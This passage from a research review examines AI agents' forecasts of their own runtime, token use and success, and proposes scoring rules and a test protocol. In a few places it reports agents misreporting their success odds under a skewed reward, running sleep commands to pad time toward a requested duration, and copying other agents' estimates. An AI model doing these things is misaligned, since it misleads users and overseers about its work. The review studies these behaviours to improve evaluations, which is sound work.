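| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training helped in all three, but the trained model beat the simple predictor only in WebShop. In the other two, counting steps and measuring output length would have given better warnings. The last column shows that the model had still learned something that step counts and output length don't contain. In WebShop, the choice of scoring formula made little difference. Six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping confidence intervals.

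Live training on ALFWorld is better evidence of foresight, because Hathidara examined the first three steps separately, and the step number predicts almost nothing that early. On those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among the tenth of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to 56–66%. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks, so the training improved its forecasts but not its task performance. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail.

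The expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, largely because average confidence dropped from 48% to 8–16%. This improvement is less impressive because failed runs last longer, so only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs and low forecasts were usually close to right. The trained agents' Brier scores over all steps ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, about the same as constant forecasts equal to their success rates would have scored.

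One version of the reward kept the agent's confidence too high. To discourage extreme answers, Hathidara added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to the score. With this addition, the most profitable answer is no longer *p* but

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4

An agent with a 5% chance of success therefore maximizes its reward by stating 18%. After training with this reward, the agent's average confidence was 16%, close to the value the formula gives, so even a small addition to a proper scoring rule can teach a model to misreport its chance of success.

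### Stopping runs that look hopeless

A forecast of failure is most useful if it can stop a run early. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if they had stopped every recorded run at its first forecast of "impossible". These forecasts came from models without special training.

| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms per forecast in successful runs |
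|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

They report that this would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench, and close to zero in Search-R1, where runs usually ended before a warning could help.

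The false alarm rates are per forecast, but one false alarm is enough to stop a run. If each forecast had an independent 3.3% chance of a false alarm, a run with 19 forecasts would have a 47% chance of being stopped by mistake. The reported loss could be as small as 4.2 points only if the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs.

Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each, half of them fail, and early stopping saves half the cost of the failed runs but loses three successes. The user saves $25, so stopping early is worthwhile only if each lost success is worth less than $8.33. The savings don't account for the cost of asking for a forecast after every turn. Because the researchers used recorded runs, they also didn't test how an agent would behave if it knew that its answer could end the run.

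### Which human methods suit agents

Remedies for optimism should work better for forecasts of success and tokens than for forecasts of minutes. Professionals gave estimates 30% higher when they were first asked about an ideal case. Sol's runtime forecasts are already too high, and the same effect would increase their bias from a factor of about 3 to 3.9.

A more accurate plan could make a runtime forecast worse. Suppose a job takes 30 requests of half a minute each, or 15 minutes. The agent expects 15 requests of two minutes each and forecasts 30 minutes. If it then lists every step and correctly expects 30 requests, its forecast rises to 60 minutes unless it also corrects its estimate of the time per request. Agents' opposite errors on minutes and tokens suggest that they expect too few steps and allow too much time for each. If so, they need to correct both estimates at once.

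A record of the agent's own past runs could improve its forecasts. An agent that starts from human durations can use the recorded runtimes to see how far to reduce its estimates. The recorded token totals include the failed tests and repeated reading that an agent's plan may leave out. The record therefore addresses the causes of both overestimates and underestimates. The agents in AgentTime's forecasting experiment had no such record.

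The evidence for this approach comes mainly from forecasts of tokens and cost. *TokenCast* used a statistical model and Smékal used trial runs, and both relied on calculations outside the agent. Using outside calculations may be important, because the models in the contract experiment stayed overconfident even when they could see their failures.

Of the methods developed for human forecasts, Jørgensen and Sjøberg's calculation of ranges from past errors seems the most suitable for agents, because it corrects bias in either direction and doesn't rely on the agent to interpret its own history. The errors should come only from runs with the same model, harness and speed setting, on similar tasks. A 90% range needs at least 19 such runs. A busy coding team could collect them within days, but a user with one unusual project may never have enough.

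Hiding estimates until every agent has answered, as in planning poker, may also be worth testing when several agents work together. Agents in the AI Village seemed to copy one another's figures, and a program can easily collect all the forecasts before sharing any of them.

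## How to design a sound test of agents' forecasts

Most of the experiments described so far asked agents to forecast only one of runtime, token count or chance of success. Several also ran each task only once. A better test would start with a question whose answer a user can act on.

### Asking about time and success together

Suppose an agent attempts the same task ten times. Six attempts succeed, after 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 50 minutes. The other four stop with a wrong result, after 12, 18, 28 and 40 minutes. Only five of the ten attempts succeed within 30 minutes, although a user might expect a working result by then because the median successful attempt takes 22.5 minutes.

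| Minutes since the start | Succeeded | Stopped without success | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 30 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

It is better to ask the agent for its chance of having a working result within each of several time limits than to ask for its median success time and success rate. For this task, a perfect forecaster would answer 20% for 15 minutes, 50% for 30 minutes and 60% for an hour. The user couldn't work out the 30-minute figure from the median success time and the 60% success rate, even if the agent forecast both exactly. The answers should never fall as the limit gets longer, so the tester can quickly check that the agent understood the question.

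The time limits should be the same for every task, such as 1, 4 and 15 minutes and 1, 4 and 16 hours. If they varied with the task, they would reveal roughly how long it takes. The agent that does the work shouldn't see the limits, because they might make it hurry. A single run without a limit then shows the outcome for every limit.

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, combine time and success in one number, the time to success. This is the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task, or infinity if it never does. They then calculate an upper limit on this number for each new task before it starts. In the example above, four attempts in ten never succeed, so no finite limit gives an 80% chance of success, and an agent asked for one would have to make up a number.

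Some studies stop the clock as soon as an outside check, such as a set of tests, confirms success. But a user normally has to wait until the agent stops. If an agent finds the right fix after 10 minutes and spends another 20 testing it, the user waits 30 minutes, so a test of forecasts for users should count all 30.

### Runs that a limit cuts off

A failed run has a known outcome, so it counts as "no success" for every time limit. If a limit or a crash cuts a run off after 22 minutes, we know only that it had not succeeded by then. Statisticians call this run right-censored. We can still use the 22 minutes we observed through survival analysis, which researchers first developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end.

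Treating runs cut off by a time limit as if they had ended on their own can distort a study's results. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, stops runs after 30 minutes. The model GLM-5 reached that limit without passing in 48.4% of its runs, so its typical failure time of 1,829 seconds, or about 30 minutes, reflects the limit rather than how long GLM-5 takes to fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in only 2% of its runs, so its typical failure time of 577 seconds is a better measure of how long it takes to fail.

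Suppose a crash had cut off the 30-minute success in the example after 22 minutes, when four other attempts were still running. Survival analysis corrects for this by dividing the missing attempt's weight equally among those four, so each counts as 1.25 attempts. Two of them later succeeded, which adds 2.5 successes to the three attempts that had succeeded within 22 minutes. The estimated success rate is therefore 5.5 out of 10, or 55%. The true rate was 60%, and counting the crashed run as a failure would have given 50%.

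The same method gives badly wrong estimates if the tester treats failed attempts as cut off. It would then shift each failed attempt's weight to the attempts still running, as if the failed one might have succeeded later. The estimated chance of success by 30 minutes would rise from 50% to 65%, and by 50 minutes it would reach 100%, because the last attempt still running happened to succeed.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem because every episode ends either when the agent makes a claim, which is the event of interest, or when it reaches the limit of 20 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also applies survival analysis to agents, but it measures time by how long the task would take a person, so its half-lives can't predict an agent's runtime.

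The correction assumes that the cut-off runs would have turned out like the others. This is reasonable when a crash ends the run but not when a user does, because users are more likely to stop a run that looks hopeless. Lotan and colleagues suggest continuing a random sample of the stopped runs in a sandbox. Suppose users stop 40 runs before the forecast upper limit, and a researcher continues 10 of them up to that limit. If 3 still haven't succeeded, each represents four of the stopped runs, for an estimated 12 misses among the 40. Counting all 40 as misses would make future limits too long, and counting none would make them too short.

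Limits also affect which successes a study can observe. With a 30-minute limit, the successful attempts in the example would average 20 minutes instead of 25. In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues scored ranges only on runs that succeeded within the budget, which leaves out the successes that need the most tokens. The agents may therefore have underestimated their token use by more than the results suggest.

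### Scores that reward honest forecasts

To score probability forecasts, the tester can calculate the Brier score, where lower is better, at each time limit and average the results. Suppose one agent accurately forecasts the true chances in the example, 20%, 50% and 60%, while a second, overconfident agent forecasts 60%, 90% and 95%. On an attempt that succeeds after 25 minutes, the overconfident agent scores 0.12 and the accurate one 0.15. Over all ten attempts, though, the accurate agent averages 0.22 and the overconfident one 0.36. If a crash ends a run after 20 minutes, the run can still count towards the 15-minute score, but not towards the later ones.

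For ranges, the standard measure is the interval score. *Measuring the performance of sensors that report uncertainty* (2014) gives a version of this formula:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × d

where L and U are the ends of the range, 1 − α is the stated confidence, and d is how far the outcome falls outside the range, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each minute outside the range costs 10 points.

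| 80% range | Outcome of 20 minutes | Outcome of 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 minutes | 30 | 30 + 10 × 20 = 230 |
| 10 to 80 minutes | 70 | 70 |

The narrow range scores better if the run is short and much worse if it is long. Raising the upper end by a minute always adds 1 point to the penalty, but it removes 10 points if the run lasts longer than the new upper end. Raising it therefore helps as long as the chance of a longer run is above 10%. The best upper end is the time the agent has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and by the same reasoning, the best lower end is the time it has a 10% chance of not exceeding.

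The tester should ask for those two points by name, not just for "an 80% range", because a range from zero to the 80% point also has 80% coverage. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports that comparing ranges is "difficult and perhaps unsolvable" when forecasters know the required coverage but not which points to give.

If the formula scores times in minutes, long tasks will dominate the average score, because a 10% overrun is penalized 60 times as heavily on a ten-hour task as on a ten-minute one. The tester can instead apply the formula to the logarithms of the times, so that the same percentage error gets the same penalty on every task. Honest answers still get the best expected score, according to a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery quoted in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018).

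A scheduler may need only an upper limit on how long a task will take. *Building Trees for Probabilistic Prediction via Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a one-sided version of the score for such limits. For a 90% confidence limit, the score is the limit plus 10 times any overrun.

### Two scores to avoid

For years, software researchers measured accuracy by the mean relative error, which divides each error's size by the actual effort and averages the results. *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* (2021) shows that this measure is flawed because it caps the error of an underestimate at 100% but not that of an overestimate. If one project is estimated at 100 units of effort and takes 10, and another is estimated at 10 and takes 100, both estimates are off by 90 units, but their relative errors are 900% and 90%.

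Forecasters can score better on this measure by guessing low. Suppose a task is equally likely to take 10 minutes or 40. A forecast of 10 minutes has an average relative error of 37.5%, compared with about 94% for a forecast of 25 and 150% for a forecast of 40. Agents usually overestimate minutes and underestimate tokens, so their token forecasts would look better on this measure even if both were off by the same factor. The typical factor avoids this problem because it gives both software projects the same error of 10.

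The *BAGEN* score, which rewards ranges that contain the true amount and are narrow relative to it, has a different weakness. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to need 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 more tokens.

| Range | Outcomes it contains | Average *BAGEN* score (higher is better) | Average 80% interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 900 | 8 of 10 | 0.03 | 900 |
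| 700 to 1,000 | 4 of 10 | 0.26 | 2,400 |

An agent that honestly reports an 80% range scores almost nothing on *BAGEN*. It would score much better with a narrow range near the top that misses six times out of ten. Lin and colleagues set no required coverage, so reporting the narrow range doesn't contradict their instructions, but the score can't show whether an agent knows how uncertain it is.

### Forecasts that change the run

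An agent that can see its own forecast may try to match it, as software teams do with their estimates. The forecast should therefore come from a separate session, as in AgentTime. A tester should also start each run from a clean copy of the project, because an agent that explores the project before forecasting may leave behind files or notes that speed up the work.

Researchers could measure how much a forecast affects an agent's runtime by giving agents made-up forecasts. They would randomly tell some agents that an earlier session had estimated 10 minutes for the task, and tell the others that it had estimated 40. If the second group takes longer on average, forecasts affect runtimes, and results from studies that asked for the forecast in the same session as the task need correcting. The message shouldn't ask the agent to work for the estimated time, because some agents follow such requests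 closely.

Some agents also run sleep commands to fill the time. The tester should therefore record when the result last changed as well as when the agent stopped. A large gap between the two suggests waiting but doesn't prove it, so it is a reason to read the transcript. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that a sleep command is direct evidence of waiting, whereas a pause in visible output could mean the model was still reasoning.

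### Serving speed

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists delays, rate limits, retries and timeouts among the causes of variation between runs. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 35 of the runs in which Fable 5.1 was given a requested duration and repeated them through another provider. The model, harness and questions were the same, but the typical factor by which runs missed the requested duration fell from 3.78 to 2.95. Some of that change may be chance, since each question ran only once per provider at each requested duration.

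If all of an agent's runs happen on an afternoon when the server is busy, its forecasts will look too short. The tester can spread runs over different days and times, and record the tokens generated, the speed and the time spent waiting for tools. From these records, the tester can estimate how long each run would have taken at a standard speed. If the agent's forecasts match those estimates but not the actual times, it judged the work well and only lacked information about the server.

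### Single runs as the measure of truth

Repeated runs of the same agent can differ a lot. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of setup and task finished in some runs but not in others. Among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same setup, and the rest came from differences between setups. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A single setup's measured success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

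Some agents' times vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on the same 50 desktop tasks. The average time per task was 89.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds between runs. But averaging over 50 tasks cancels out most of the variation in individual tasks. If the tasks vary independently, the time for a single task would typically vary by about 2.2 × √50, or 15 seconds, between runs.

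Averaging several runs of each task reduces how much this variation lowers the compression exponent. If the true exponent is β, the measured one is on average about

β × S/(S + W/n)

where S is the variance of typical runtimes between tasks, W is the variance between runs of the same task, both on a log scale, and n is the number of runs averaged for each task. Suppose typical runtimes have a standard deviation of a factor of 3 and repeated runs one of a factor of 2. A forecaster who knows every task's typical runtime would then get an exponent of 0.72 with one run per task and 0.91 with four.

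In the early ProgramBench study, Claude Opus 4.8's exponent was 0.24. Chance alone could have lowered a true exponent of 1 that far only if the variance between runs of the same program was over three times the variance between programs. Poor forecasting therefore probably also lowered the exponent, but nobody repeated the runs to check.

Repeated runs also show the best accuracy any forecaster could reach. They needn't cover every task. At list prices, AgentTime's 666 runs without a requested duration cost about $10,000, or $15 each. Running each of the three agents four more times on 60 of the 222 tasks would cost about $11,000 in total.

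### Separating difficulty, position and foresight

To separate the effects of task difficulty, position in the run and foresight about a single attempt, Hathidara changes which forecasts the AUROC compares. The table gives results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, before any special training, on 128 household tasks. The last column shows how well the step number alone separates successes from failures when earlier steps get higher scores.

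| Forecasts compared | What can raise the AUROC | Model | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two steps | Difficulty, position, foresight | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Any two of the first three steps | Mainly difficulty and foresight | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Task averages over the first three steps | Difficulty | 0.83 | Not given |
| Steps from attempts at the same task | Position, foresight | 0.65 | 0.75 |
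| The same step of attempts at the same task | Foresight | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Counting steps does better than the forecasts in the first row, so their score is less impressive than it looks. Comparing task averages replaces every forecast with the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks matter. The high result there, 0.83, shows that the model could soon tell which tasks were hard for it. The last row removes the effects of both difficulty and position, so its 0.63 is the evidence that the model could tell a good attempt from a bad one. That is well below the result for difficulty.

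Comparing runs of the same task requires tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Hathidara had only 20 such tasks out of 128 in the first three steps. GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun* would have provided only two out of 50, because it fully solved 42 tasks in all five standard runs and 6 in none. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, five attempts will include both a success and a failure 94% of the time. At a 90% chance, that falls to 41%. Testers should therefore include tasks of medium difficulty, even if those tasks are less typical of everyday work.

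Forecasts made before the work starts can show only whether the agent knows which tasks are hard or long. They can't show whether it can predict how one attempt at a task will differ from another, since all attempts look the same at that point.

The steps of one run also share the same outcome, so they are not independent evidence. For the live agent, Hathidara calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. The intervals for the recorded runs come from resampling single steps, and Hathidara warns that they are too narrow. Hathidara also chose the main measure in advance. No version of the training met the criterion set for that measure, and readers might never have learned this if Hathidara had chosen the measure afterwards.

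### What to compare the agent with

An agent's forecasts should be compared with a constant guess, which is the median runtime of the other tasks or, for success, their average success rate. An agent that can't beat this baseline has shown no useful knowledge of individual tasks. Random guessing is a weaker baseline. *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* proposes measuring how much smaller a forecaster's average error is than that of random guesses. But for tasks that take 5, 15 and 45 minutes, guessing another task's time at random gives an average error of 26.7 minutes, while always guessing 15 gives 13.3. A forecaster that always guessed 15 would therefore score 50% better than chance without distinguishing any two tasks.

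**The median of similar past runs** is the simplest form of the outside view. The past runs should not include any runs of the task being forecast. *TokenCast* keeps all runs of a task together, either in the data used to build the forecaster or in the data used to test it, because otherwise the forecaster could memorise the answer.

A test can compare agents' forecasts with those of an outside predictor, such as a statistical model that combines past runs with features of the new task. Before the work started, *TokenCast*'s errors were on average 2.2% larger than those of the best competing method for each benchmark and model, so agents were not obviously neglecting useful information at that stage. Once the work was under way, its errors were 27.8% smaller. The 90% ranges it gave at the start contained 82.0% of outcomes, far more than the agents' own ranges did.

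AgentTime compares agents with people only through older studies of people forecasting their own work. A fairer comparison would ask experienced users of an agent to forecast its runtime from the same task description the agent gets. Both the users and the agent should answer once without records of past runs and once with them. If people do better only when both have the records, the agent uses the records less well than people do.

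A useful fifth comparison is with another AI model's forecasts of the same runtimes. If Astra forecasts Fable 5.1's runtimes as well as Fable 5.1 does, Fable 5.1's forecasts come from general knowledge about tasks rather than information about itself.

### A compact protocol

1. Fix the tasks, the main measures and the rules for leaving out runs before collecting any data.
2. Choose several kinds of work, with short and long tasks in each kind and some tasks that the agent only sometimes solves.
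3. In a new session, ask for the chance of success within each of the fixed time limits, and for the runtimes that the agent has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of not exceeding.
4. Run the task in another new session without showing the agent the forecast or any limit. Repeat at least a quarter of the tasks five times.
5. Keep the clock outside the agent's reach, and record speed, tokens, waiting time and why each run stopped.
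6. Check every result independently. Count failures as never succeeding and treat cut-off runs as censored.
7. Score probabilities with the Brier score and ranges with the interval score on a log scale. Calculate the compression exponent separately for each kind of work.
8. Compare the agent with the baselines on the same tasks, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling tasks.

The table checks five of the main studies against the parts of this protocol that matter most.

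| Study | Time and success together | Forecast kept out of the run | Repeated runs of a task | Score rewards honesty | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (AgentTime) | No | Yes | No | For single guesses | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Not described | Not for ranges | In one environment |
| *TokenCast* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kaddour and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Recalibration only |
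| Hathidara | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*TokenCast* meets the most conditions, with 11,712 recorded runs of 240 tasks, about eight per task for each of its six models. But it forecasts token use whether or not the run succeeds. Lotan and colleagues combine time with success and handle cut-off runs correctly, but their forecasts come from a statistical model, not the agent. AgentTime is the only study in the table that measures runtime. A sound test could reuse its tasks, timer and separate sessions, and would mainly need to add repeated runs, a few baselines and a question about the chance of success within each limit.
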